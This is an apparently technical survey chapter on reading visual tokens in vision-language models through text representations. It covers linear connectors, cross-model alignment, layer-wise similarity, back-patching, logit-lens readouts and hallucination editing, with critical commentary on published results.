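In the example, an image with one cat patch and one dog patch has the centred vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), which matches nothing. Scoring each word by its best-matching patch finds both animals. But it will also find things that aren't there, because every word gets as many chances to match as there are patches, and a few text vectors may be close neighbours of almost any patch. Averaging is safer when the patches all belong to one object.

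### Simple maps between frozen models

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested how much visual information a single matrix can pass to a language model. They froze a vision encoder and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, and trained just the linear layer between them to produce captions. They compared encoders trained with different amounts of language: CLIP on images with captions, NF-ResNet on images with category labels, and BEIT on images alone.

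| Encoder | Caption score (COCO) | Names the right animal |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet, random weights | 4.8 | 0.4% |

The caption score, CIDEr-D, rewards informative words that also appear in human captions. With CLIP, the single matrix beat the researchers' own version of MAGMA, which also trains the encoder and adds trained layers to the language model, and which scored 47.5. When GPT-J named the wrong animal from BEIT's vectors, that animal was on average about as closely related to the right one as the wrong animals it named with the other encoders. So the matrix carried over something like "small and furry" without the animal's name. That wasn't enough to answer questions. Given four worked examples, GPT-J scored 31.7% with BEIT's vectors and 37.0% with no image.

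A small map is also enough for much larger models. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports a connector that joins a 400-million-parameter vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a frozen language model with 743 billion parameters. The connector has 50 million parameters and is not a single matrix. The combined model scored 56.8 on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about images.

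The language model can use these vectors, but like other soft prompts, they don't have to resemble any word. A caption can also include details that don't come from the image. For example, a model that recognises a beach may mention a sandcastle because the two often occur together in text.

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether connectors generalise. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with an encoder that had learned only from ImageNet's labelled photographs, and removed certain concepts, such as pizza and umbrella, from the image–text training data. The encoder and the language model had each learned these concepts separately. The finished model named them in 21.5% of test images, against 87.3% when the training data included them. With much smaller models, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%. Much of what a connector learns therefore seems to be links between individual concepts and their names, rather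 than a general mapping. The scoring may exaggerate this somewhat, since an answer had to contain the concept's name. For example, the model reasonably described one pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, but this counted as a miss.

### How alike are separately trained models?

If vision and language models arrived at similar representations by themselves, a map between them would have less to learn. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they do, and increasingly so as models improve. This is the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each pair $i$, take the $k = 10$ images nearest to the image and the 10 captions nearest to the caption, and count how many pairs appear in both lists:

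$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with larger collections. The average overlap between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. Two vision models, or two language models, kept their agreement as the collection grew. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car is just another car, but in a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose and the language model's is a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the detail within them differently.

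They also found that the tendency of better language models to align better with vision models disappears once recent language models are included. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general-knowledge scores and alignment with a vision model was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Using careful descriptions restores the trend but doesn't answer the objection about detail, because Herbst and colleagues also used collections of 1,024 pairs. They add that about 100 dimensions capture most of the alignment, out of the thousands in a language model's hidden state, so a map may have only a small shared part to use.

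*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports using the geometry that separately trained image and text models share to align them without captions or any other matched pairs. The alignment worked better when the models' geometry was more similar.

Comparing neighbours treats both sides equally, but a readout goes from images to text. He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, measured each direction separately. For every pair of layers, they fitted a matrix that predicts one model's vectors $Y$ from the other's vectors $X$ for the same 1,000 captioned photographs,

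$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert XW - Y\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ discourages large weights, and checked the predictions on examples left out of the fit. Predictions were best in the middle and late layers of both models. From language to vision, even early language layers predicted late vision layers well. From vision to language, early vision layers predicted almost nothing, and the fit improved only as the vision layers got deeper. Anyone fitting a map from a vision encoder to text should therefore start from its later layers.

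Turning the photographs grey barely affected the fit, while removing the foreground objects reduced it sharply. The information that image and text vectors share seems to be mostly about what is in the scene, so a map that relies on it may be a poor guide to colour. Koepke and Herbst and their colleagues used one vector per image, as did He and colleagues. None of them tested whether a single patch can predict a word.

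### Directions from text, applied to images

A vision-language model built on a text model has a further advantage, because its visual tokens pass through layers that learned from text. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested whether directions found in the text model still work in these layers. They scaled the directions by a strength $\alpha$ and added them to the hidden states, much as Ferrando and colleagues did inside the vision encoder.

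A blog post of the same title describes adding a "red" direction from the text-only model Gemma 2 to PaliGemma 2's visual tokens at layer 20 while the model processes a plain yellow-orange image. The model still answers yellow-orange at $\alpha = 25$, but it answers orange at 50 and red at 75.

Such directions can also improve answers. For counting, they took the average hidden state of number words in 20 short sentences and subtracted the average of the other words. Adding this direction raised Idefics3-8B's counting accuracy on CLEVR, a test with computer-generated scenes, from 59.8% to 94.0%, the largest gain. On CV-Bench, where they tuned the layer and the strength, the best gains were 7.3 points for spatial relations and 3.3 for counting. They also chose for each new dataset whether to change the visual tokens, the text tokens or both, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the visual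 tokens responded.

The colour example is the more direct evidence. It shows that the later layers respond to a text direction added at image positions. A readout would need the model to represent a red object by that same direction when nobody adds it, and the example doesn't show this.

### Training the connector to be readable

The maps considered so far either come from fitting an existing model's vectors or serve only to make the language model's answers better. A developer can instead train the connector so that its output is easy to read. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, call their version VISTA. They start from sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's text, whose directions already have descriptions, and add a second term to the usual loss:

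$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell\big(h^{(\ell)}\big) - h^{(\ell)} \big\rVert^2$$

$\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(h)$ is the autoencoder's approximation of the visual token $h$ at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the set of layers where the term applies. The term is small when a few text directions are enough to rebuild the visual token. Since the error grows with the square of a vector's length, the term probably also pushes visual tokens towards the length of text tokens. Only the connector, a single linear layer, changes during training. The autoencoders would be less reliable if the language model changed too. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) used the same frozen setup without the extra term.

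To score the readouts, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active directions at each layer and asked another model whether at least one description fitted something in the image. With DINOv2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the extra term roughly tripled the rate of matches. They then edited the visual tokens covering an object, subtracting its text direction to remove it or adding another to replace it. A judge model gave 2 for a clean change, 1 if the new description also invented details, and 0 for failure. The averages over 100 photographs were:

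| Method | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Best method that edits CLIP's own vectors | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| Text directions with DINOv2, no extra term | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Kravets and colleagues report gains of 35% and 47% over the best earlier methods, but those methods used CLIP, and VISTA does worse than they do when it also uses CLIP. The second row is the fairer comparison, and there the extra term accounts for nearly all of the difference. The encoder matters because the edits are local. The visual token that most strongly activated an object's direction lay on the object 93% of the time with DINOv2 and 20% of the time with CLIP. Even when a removal succeeded, the description often gained invented details, as 49 of the 100 did. After the removal of a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there.

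VISTA changes the model under inspection because its connector produces different visual tokens from an ordinary one. The model's answers change too, slightly for the worse on most tests with the smallest Gemma and mostly for the better with an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A good readout from VISTA is therefore evidence about the VISTA model, but not about what the visual tokens in an existing copy of LLaVA mean. To interpret those tokens, a researcher has to fit a map to the trained model without changing it. A poor readout is then ambiguous, because the map may be at fault or the visual token may contain nothing that words describe. A developer who hasn't yet released a model can avoid the problem by training the readable connector first and releasing that version.

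## At which layers image and text representations line up

Comparing visual tokens with text vectors can work as a readout only at layers where the two are similar in the ways the comparison relies on. Researchers disagree about which layers those are. Most experiments suggest the middle or later layers, but one found recognisable matches at layer 1. If images and text line up only late, a nonsensical readout from a visual token at layer 2 is little evidence about what the token contains.

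### Rebuilding visual tokens from text features

VISTA trains a connector to produce visual tokens that text-trained sparse autoencoders can reconstruct. The same autoencoders can test how closely an ordinary connector's visual tokens resemble text at each layer. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* applies this test to a frozen CLIP encoder and a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, connected by a single trained matrix.

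For the $N = 256$ visual tokens at layer $\ell$, the researchers computed the average squared error, the same quantity as in VISTA's extra term, and the share of the dictionary in use:

$$S_\ell = \frac{1}{ND}\sum_i n_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of active features for token $i$ and $D$ is the size of the dictionary. They averaged both over 5,000 examples and compared them with text-only versions that gave the same information. For another 1,000 examples, they had GPT-4o check the descriptions of the three strongest features against the image, much as Kravets and colleagues did for VISTA. They excluded features that were active on more than 5% of the images, since those would fit almost anything.

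The error and the number of active features fell, matching descriptions became much more common, and all three measures settled at around layer 18 of 26. The researchers conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with text in the early layers and align with the language model's own features in the middle to late layers.

Vector length may account for some of the early mismatch. Suppose a visual token pointed in the same direction as a text vector but was 40 times as long. Features typically switch on when a score passes a fixed threshold, and a longer vector pushes more scores past it. The squared error could also grow by a factor of 1,600. Both curves would then indicate misalignment even though the directions matched. The description test is less sensitive to length, but it has a different problem because early features in a language model tend to concern particular words and spellings,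 which seldom describe a photograph.

### Copying later visual tokens into earlier layers

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, tested whether late alignment affects a model's answers. They built five tasks with matching image and text versions, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. Models usually did better on the text. For example, when asked for the colour of an object at a given position in a row, Gemma-3-12B was right 76.1% of the time from a written description and 46.0% from an image.

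To locate the difference, they identified the model components that mattered for each version and swapped them between versions. Components that processed the question or produced the answer worked almost as well in the other version. Swapping the components that processed the image or the list worked no better than swapping in random ones. So the two versions differ mainly in how the model processes the image or the list.

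They then measured how closely the visual tokens resembled the matching text at the same layer:

$$A_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j \cos\big(h_{i,\text{image}}^{(\ell)},\, h_{j,\text{text}}^{(\ell)}\big)$$

This similarity increased with depth, but much of the increase came after the question and answer positions had received the image information they use. The answers might have been better if the more text-like versions had been available in earlier layers. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used a method they call back-patching, in which they ran the model once, saved the visual tokens from a later layer, and wrote them into an earlier layer in a second run.

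Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to text. It also rose on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test:

| Model | Ordinary run | With back-patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.0% | 68.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 62.2% | 66.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.7% | 70.3% |

These gains are somewhat inflated because Nikankin and colleagues searched many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each model and task. Back-patching also sends the visual tokens through some layers twice, so extra computation might explain the improvement. To check this, they back-patched the text versions too, and these gained less than the image versions in about 79% of cases. Repeating back-patching several times nearly always made the answers worse, as one would expect if the vectors drifted away from what the early layers can process.

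A "later" layer can still be far from the output. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, the best source layer was 11 on two of the tasks and 15 on another.

### Making a picture to match a word

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, start with a word and search for a picture whose visual tokens match the word's vector at a chosen layer. If a different model recognises the picture, the vector must hold some information about what the thing looks like, in a form that visual tokens share.

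The vector for a word $w$ is its hidden state at layer $\ell$, minus the average hidden state of 100 assorted words such as "gondola" and "knowledge":

$$t_\ell(w) = h^{(\ell)}(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{w'} h^{(\ell)}(w')$$

For a picture $I$, they subtract the average visual token of a plain grey image, $\mu_{\text{grey}}$, and combine the patches with weights $\alpha_i$ that favour patches similar to the word's vector and close to the centre:

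$$v_\ell(I) = \sum_i \alpha_i\big(h_i^{(\ell)} - \mu_{\text{grey}}^{(\ell)}\big)$$

They then start from a grey image and adjust its pixels over 600 steps to maximise $\cos(v_\ell(I), t_\ell(w))$.

An unrestricted search of this kind often produces meaningless patterns that exploit quirks of one model. To discourage this, Wybitul and colleagues build the picture as a sum of components at many resolutions, from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448 pixels, and randomly shift it and add noise at every step. GPT-5, which is not used in the search, then guesses in one word what the resulting picture shows. In an easier version, the prompt also gives the category, such as "animal".

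They tried over 100 concepts at seven layers of Gemma 3 4B, which has 34. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised roughly these shares:

| Category | Concepts | With category hint | Without hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | over 50% | 45% |
| Activities | 10 | 50% | 15% |
| Seasons | 4 | 70% | almost none |
| Celebrations | 6 | 30% | almost none |
| Famous people | 10 | almost none | almost none |

The result for animals is the most convincing because it barely depends on the hint. Wybitul and colleagues argue that lucky guesses are negligible even with hints, since most categories have dozens of possible answers. Seasons are an exception, because always answering "autumn" would score 25%, though 70% is still well above that.

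Many of the pictures contain the written name of the concept instead of a drawing of it. This also aligns images with text, but it is of little use for reading a photograph of a dog. Wybitul and colleagues did not count how often this happened, but they note that the successes for objects and cities without hints often involved writing.

At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell to almost zero in nearly every category. With hints, it recovered to 15–25% for animals, celebrations and cities at layers 25 and 30. Without hints, recognition of animals recovered to 35–40%. A hint should only make the question easier, so the higher rate without hints suggests that rates based on ten animals can be noisy.

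The collapse doesn't seem to happen in every model. When Wybitul and colleagues repeated the animal test on InternVL 3 8B, the pictures stayed recognisable in the middle layers. The collapse in Gemma also doesn't prove that its image and text representations stop lining up at those layers. In a separate test, the researchers compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with photographs of each fruit and with white noise. When they averaged the patches, both words were closer to the noise than to the photographs at about layers 15 to 22. But when they counted only the best-matching patch, each word still matched photographs of its own fruit better than photographs of the other fruit.

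They also replaced the weights $\alpha_i$ with a plain average, and the collapse remained. This is a weak test because the original weights at those layers were already close to even. Apart from the effect of a patch's position, a cosine difference of 0.2 changed its weight by a factor of only about 1.5. Sharper weights might have worked better, although layer 10 used the same setting without collapse.

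A recognisable picture is evidence of alignment, but an unrecognisable one may only mean that the search failed. No layer gave a recognisable picture for famous people, nationalities, or tasks such as translating or summarising. Summarising may have failed because it has no obvious appearance, but that can't explain the failure for Marilyn Monroe. Her name is split into several word pieces, which the method averages, and early layers may not yet have combined them into a representation of her. In the Patchscopes example, Vicuna took about six layers to go from representing "Wales" to representing Diana.

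A readout can fail even when the search produces a successful picture, because the search shows only that some image matches the word, and that image may be unlike any photograph. The fruit test is closer to a readout, but it compares several images against one word, while a readout compares several words against one image. The similarities for "apple" and "orange" were on different scales. If one word scores higher than the other on every image, a readout will always return that word, even if the word's own score is highest for the right fruit.

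### How much visual tokens change

The alignment could come from visual tokens moving towards text tokens, or the reverse. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) tracked both through LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured how many directions the tokens occupied at each layer and how sharply their paths turned from one layer to the next. These measures levelled off early for visual tokens but kept changing for text tokens.

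Replacing the visual tokens at one layer with those from an earlier layer barely changed the meaning of the model's captions, however far apart the two layers were. When text tokens were replaced in the same way, the captions differed more from the originals as the distance between the layers grew.

*Process then Retrieve* reports a similar experiment on the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B. It measures the effect by the KL divergence between the model's original next-word probabilities $P$ and those after the change, $Q$:

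$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Copying visual tokens from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 gave an average of 0.20, while copying text tokens gave 34.23. Identical probabilities would give 0.

The contrast exaggerates the difference between images and text. The text tokens include the position that produces the answer, and overwriting that position in a late layer discards most of what the model has computed. Visual tokens affect the answer only if another position uses them, and a patch in the last three layers leaves little opportunity for that. Copying the early visual tokens into the middle layers had a larger effect (0.89).

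When Ghosh and colleagues removed the visual tokens entirely from the deeper layers, captions got worse, and so did single-word answers, but by less. So a model writing a caption does use visual tokens in deep layers, though earlier versions of those tokens work nearly as well. This is compatible with the gains from back-patching, because a substitution can preserve the meaning of most captions and still change the answers to a few per cent of questions.

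A visual token's content can also change while its vectors at consecutive layers remain very similar. In PaliGemma-3B, the cosine similarity between a visual token's vectors at consecutive layers stays high through the first ten layers and later falls to about 0.91. But these are raw vectors, and image vectors have a large part in common. If that shared part is (10, 0) and a token moves from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.98, even though everything that distinguished the token from other visual tokens has reversed.

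Visual tokens may also change slowly because their vectors are long, rather than because they need no further processing. The same update turns a long vector less than a short one. *The Unseen Bias* reports that in LLaVA-1.5, visual tokens enter the language model with an average length of about 40, compared with 1.08 for text tokens. At these lengths, an update of length 1 at a right angle to each token would turn the text token by 43 degrees and the visual token by 1.4.

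Measurements in several models support this explanation. Kimi-VL's connector produces visual tokens with a length of about 5, and its visual and text tokens change direction at more similar rates. Adding a layer that gives both kinds of token the same length also brought the rates closer together in a LLaVA-type model. But in Ovis 2.5, the rates are nearly the same even though visual tokens have a length of 64 and text tokens 1.38. Ovis builds its visual tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, so the explanation may not extend to every design.

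### When image vectors stay outside the sequence

All of these experiments used models that place visual tokens in the input sequence. The comparison by Suharitdamrong and colleagues also covered two designs that keep image vectors outside it. One uses added cross-attention blocks, as Flamingo does. The other supplies the image vectors to the language model's existing attention at each layer:

$$h' = \mathrm{Attn}\big(h,\; [p^{(\ell)};\, h],\; [p^{(\ell)};\, h]\big)$$

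The text positions $h$ can use information from the image vectors $p^{(\ell)}$ and from each other, but the language model never updates the image vectors.

In the design that put visual tokens in the sequence, those tokens changed most in the later layers, while text tokens changed most in the early ones. Suharitdamrong and colleagues projected both onto the three directions along which the vectors varied most. Image and text vectors formed separate cones in the middle layers and merged by the last ones, but in the other two designs they never merged.

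In those designs, image vectors won't necessarily match text better at later layers, and each layer would probably need its own map to text. A model can evidently still use image vectors that never come to resemble text. The version that used the existing attention came close to the in-sequence version on many tests, though it fell well behind on reading text in images and on video.

However, three directions are a small sample of a hidden state, and an offset between image and text can dominate them and hide a smaller part that both share. The merging in the last layers is therefore better evidence about whole vectors than about individual concepts. This evidence also comes from the smallest model trained in the study, which has half a billion parameters.

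### Why the methods point to different layers

Each method makes alignment easier to detect at some layers than at others. The logit lens, which Neo and colleagues used to find object names at image patches in later layers, works best on hidden states that are nearly ready for output, so it is likely to miss alignment in earlier layers.

The autoencoders and the similarity measure $A_\ell$ avoid that problem by comparing visual tokens with text from the same layer. But they assume that the best match for a visual token is text at the same depth. The encoder has already processed an image before it reaches layer 1, while a word's hidden state at layer 1 contains little information about its context. Krojer and colleagues found that early visual tokens most resemble text from the middle layers, around 8 to 16. Suppose a visual token's hidden state stays the same across layers, while the hidden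 state for "dog" starts 80 degrees away from it and is 30 degrees away by the middle layers. The same-layer cosine would rise from 0.17 to 0.87 only because the text's hidden state changed.

Early layers are better suited to making a picture from a word. Wybitul and colleagues take the vector from the word's position because early layers hold most of their information about the word there. In later layers, the hidden state at that position is increasingly used to predict the next word, so it may be a poorer target. The researchers' method also subtracts an average from the image vectors and another from the text vectors. It can succeed even if the two share only a small component, whereas an autoencoder has to rebuild the entire visual token, including whatever is specific to images.

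These differences allow both findings to be true. An early visual token could contain a modest component that matches the text vector for "dog", while the rest of its long vector looks nothing like text. Centring would reveal the match at layer 1, but the whole vector would resemble text only in later layers.

Alignment also varies by model. Using their same-layer measure, Nikankin and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B was already highly aligned through most of its layers, unlike the other two models they tested. Wybitul and colleagues found their early matches mainly in a smaller model from the same family, while the autoencoder results come from Gemma 2 with a connector trained specially for the experiment. Some of the disagreement may disappear if someone applies all three methods to one model. The collapse in Gemma 3's middle layers would still need an explanation, because most other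 evidence suggests a good match there.

When decoding a visual token at an early layer, it makes sense to subtract the averages and compare the result with text representations from deeper layers. If the logit lens failed to find a concept at that early layer, this would be weak evidence that the concept is missing.

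## Reading image tokens with the model's own vocabulary

A language model has two vectors for every word piece, one in the embedding matrix $W_E$ and one in the unembedding matrix $W_U$. Comparing a visual token with either set of vectors gives a readout without training, a target prompt or a collection of text.

### Two formulas

The embedding readout scores each word piece $w$ by cosine similarity and returns the few that score highest:

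$$s_w = \cos\big(h_i^{(\ell)},\, W_E[w]\big)$$

This comparison makes the most sense at layer 0, where the connector's output enters the language model alongside ordinary rows of $W_E$. Even there, Krojer and colleagues found fitting words for at least a third of visual tokens with OLMo, but for fewer than a fifth with Qwen2.

The logit lens uses the output side:

$$p_\ell(w \mid i) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\,W_U\big)_w$$

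Norm is the rescaling that the model itself applies just before $W_U$, and it removes most of the effect of a visual token's unusual length. The final hidden state is the current one plus every update still to come:

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L}\big(a_i^{(m)} + f_i^{(m)}\big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the remaining layers' updates to zero and returns the word piece that the model would then predict at this position.

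### One token from layer 0 to the last layer

A researcher can take a visual token from a white plate in a photograph, apply $W_U$ to its hidden state at layer 0 and after every later layer, and record the top word each time. The position and the matrix stay the same, so only a change in the hidden state can change the top word.

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) includes traces of this kind for LLaVA-1.6-7B. Tokens sampled from the plate gave nothing useful in the early layers, but from the middle layers onward their top words included "plate", "white" and "round". For tokens from a hat and a bowl, "hat" and "bowl" were already at the top in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" followed later. The layer at which visual tokens become readable therefore varies, even within one model.

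The top word can change suddenly from one layer to the next even when the token's hidden state barely changes. Suppose "the" scores 4.0 and "plate" scores 3.9 after one layer, and "plate" rises to 4.1 after the next. The top word switches from the uninformative "the" to the correct "plate" because of a small change in score. Listing several top words with their scores shows how small the change is.

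### Where LLaVA holds information about an object

Neo and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of these readouts in LLaVA. Before reading any tokens, they tested which ones mattered. They searched COCO, a large labelled collection, for photographs in which a small object appeared only once. They kept a photograph only if LLaVA-1.5 named the object normally but failed to when noise covered it. This ruled out objects the model could guess from the rest of the scene, and left 4,318 photographs.

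They then used the test described earlier, replacing several sets of visual tokens with an average vector, and compared the effect on three tasks. The model had to describe the image, say whether the object was present, or complete an answer to a question such as "What is on the bed?". The last task used 100 hand-picked photographs. The table gives the share of previously correct responses that became wrong.

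| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only (12.6) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and tokens up to two away (60) | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Tokens that most influenced a "yes" answer (40) | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Unusually long vectors (3.1) | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |
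| Random tokens (40) | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The unusually long vectors belong to background patches where, according to earlier research, vision encoders store information about the whole image. LLaVA relied little on these vectors here, but it did rely on the tokens next to the object, so a readout limited to the object's exact outline would miss some relevant information.

Each percentage in the first two columns appears to be based on about 40 photographs, although the full set has 4,318. All of them are whole numbers of 39ths or 41sts (28 out of 39 is 71.8%, for example). The results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, are consistent with a sample of several hundred and show the same pattern. Replacing the object and adjacent tokens in LLaVA-Phi spoiled 83% of descriptions and 86% of yes/no answers.

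Neo and colleagues also blocked attention from these tokens to the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect. Performance on the open questions fell by 18% when they blocked it in layers 15 to 24, and by 33% when they blocked it in every layer. The answer position therefore gets some object information directly from these tokens, mostly in the middle and later layers. Since most answers stayed correct, the rest of the information must arrive by another route, perhaps through the words of the question.

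The logit lens also worked best in late layers. On 170 photographs with larger objects, its top word was the object's label at 23.7% of the object's positions, averaged over photographs. That figure uses the best layer for each photograph, which was layer 25.7 of 33 on average. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the same measure was 6.5%, and the best layer was 25.1 of 29 on average.

Choosing the best layer after seeing the results raises these rates above what a user would get. The rates also undercount correct readouts, because requiring the exact label excludes some that were more specific. For example, a sweater yielded "diam" and "cross", apparently for its diamond and cross patterns.

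### Finding and removing invented objects

Vision-language models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture, an error known as hallucination. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, used the logit lens to detect such objects. For each object $o$ in a caption, they took the highest probability of its name at any visual token and any layer:

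$$c_o = \max_{\ell,\,i}\; p_\ell(o \mid i)$$

They call this the model's internal confidence. Their baseline is the probability the model gave the word when writing the caption. The table shows how well each score separates real objects from invented ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The first two rows come from 5,000 COCO photographs and the last two from 500.

| Model | Probability in the caption | Internal confidence |
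|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Cambrian-1-8B | 0.73 | 0.83 |

The visual tokens add useful information in all four models, but they add less in the two newer ones, where the caption probability is already a better guide.

The same probabilities show roughly where an object is. Jiang and colleagues coloured each patch by the probability of the object's name and used a threshold to separate object from background. This classified 76.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 67.3% for a map of LLaVA's attention. A method that used only CLIP reached 75.6%, so the vision encoder may supply much of the location information.

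To remove an object, they took the hidden state $t$ of its name from a text run and changed every visual token $h$ that pointed partly in the same direction:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{h\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t \qquad \text{if } h\cdot t > 0$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the component of $h$ along $t$. For LLaVA-1.5 they used $\alpha = 3.5$, taking $t$ from layer 21 and editing visual tokens at layer 19. Since $h'\cdot t = (1-\alpha)\,h\cdot t$, this edit reverses the component and makes it 2.5 times as large.

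The edit removed invented objects from LLaVA's captions in 86.0% of cases, but real ones in only 6.9%. Jiang and colleagues infer that invented objects are represented more weakly in the visual tokens. However, almost any edit may remove mentions the model is unsure of. Testing an equally large edit in a random direction would help distinguish the two explanations.

The difference is useful because wrongly editing out a real object does little harm. They therefore edited out every object whose internal confidence fell below a threshold, 0.1 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.2 for InstructBLIP. On 500 photographs, the number of invented objects fell from 583 to 444 in LLaVA-1.5 and from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP. With OPERA, an earlier method that changes how the model selects words, LLaVA-1.5 invented 462 objects and InstructBLIP 472.

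The definition of internal confidence gives it two weaknesses. It is a maximum, taken in LLaVA-1.5 over 576 image tokens and 32 layers, so one stray value among 18,432 can make an absent object look present. An object that is in the image can also score low when the model gives another name for it a higher probability. Jiang and colleagues suggest that "person" does badly because image patches showing people yield words such as "skier", "doctor" or "girl".

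Veikherman and colleagues replaced the probability with a rank. To test whether a car is yellow, they compare "yellow" only with other colours and compute the share of these competitors $C$ that rank below it:

$$s_\ell(i) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{u\in C}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{rank}_\ell(i,u) > \mathrm{rank}_\ell(i,\text{yellow})\big]$$

"Yellow" can then get a perfect score even if a comma and a hundred other word pieces rank above it. They average the score over the object's tokens and give a small trained classifier one value per layer instead of a single maximum. For colours in LLaVA-1.6, AUROC rose from 0.79 with internal confidence to 0.97 with this method. For telling an object's own region from the rest of the picture, it rose from 0.53 to 0.90.

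These tests don't repeat the original comparison of real and invented objects. The second test is probably also biased against taking a maximum, since the rest of the picture usually has more patches than the object and so more chances of a high value. The new method changes two things at once, by using ranks and by keeping the layers separate. It also needs labelled examples and a marked object region. It is better suited to checking a known candidate than to identifying what an unfamiliar patch contains.

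### Why many readouts make no sense

The logit lens also works poorly in the early layers of models that process only text, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, it often returned the current input word through more than half the layers. So even on text, the lens can return the current word in one model and a guess at the next word in another.

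Another difficulty is that the vocabulary consists of word pieces. A model may split "belfry" into "b", "elf" and "ry", so that no single entry can name a belfry. Neo and colleagues found "swe" at image tokens for a sweater and "gaz" at those for a child in a go-kart, and completed them as "sweater" and "gaze". Someone who hadn't seen the picture might complete "gaz" as "gazebo". Some readouts were also in other languages, such as the Chinese and Korean words for "year" and "month" that one photograph produced.

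Because $W_U$ scores what should come next, a readout can depend on a patch without naming what the patch shows. Krojer and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of printed text. At a patch showing the word "couch", the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", which would continue it as "couches" or "couch potato". Such continuations would be much harder to recognise if the patch showed an ordinary object.

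Words can also appear at patches they don't describe. In a photograph of several apples, Neo and colleagues found numbers at background tokens, possibly a count of the apples. Replacing those tokens at the input changed neither the numbers nor the model's description. The numbers must have come from processing inside the language model, where a later position can draw on earlier patches through attention. A readout at a background patch is therefore weak evidence about that part of the picture.

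Common words can also outrank the names of objects in the image. In *Revisit What You See*, Cho and Kim (2025) applied the logit lens to the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 173,173 visual tokens from 500 photographs. The top word named an object in the photograph for only 2.03% of the tokens. Background patches often produced function words such as "the". When Cho and Kim restricted the candidates to 176 object names, the rate rose to 40.44%.

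The second figure shows that object information was present below the common words, but it is easy to read too much into that figure. A token counted as correct if its top word named any object in the picture, even one far from the patch. A readout that favoured a frequent object such as "person" everywhere would also score well. Allowing 30 guesses raised the rate to 89.24%, but there were only 176 candidates. If five candidates fit the picture, 30 random guesses would include at least one of them about 61% of the time.

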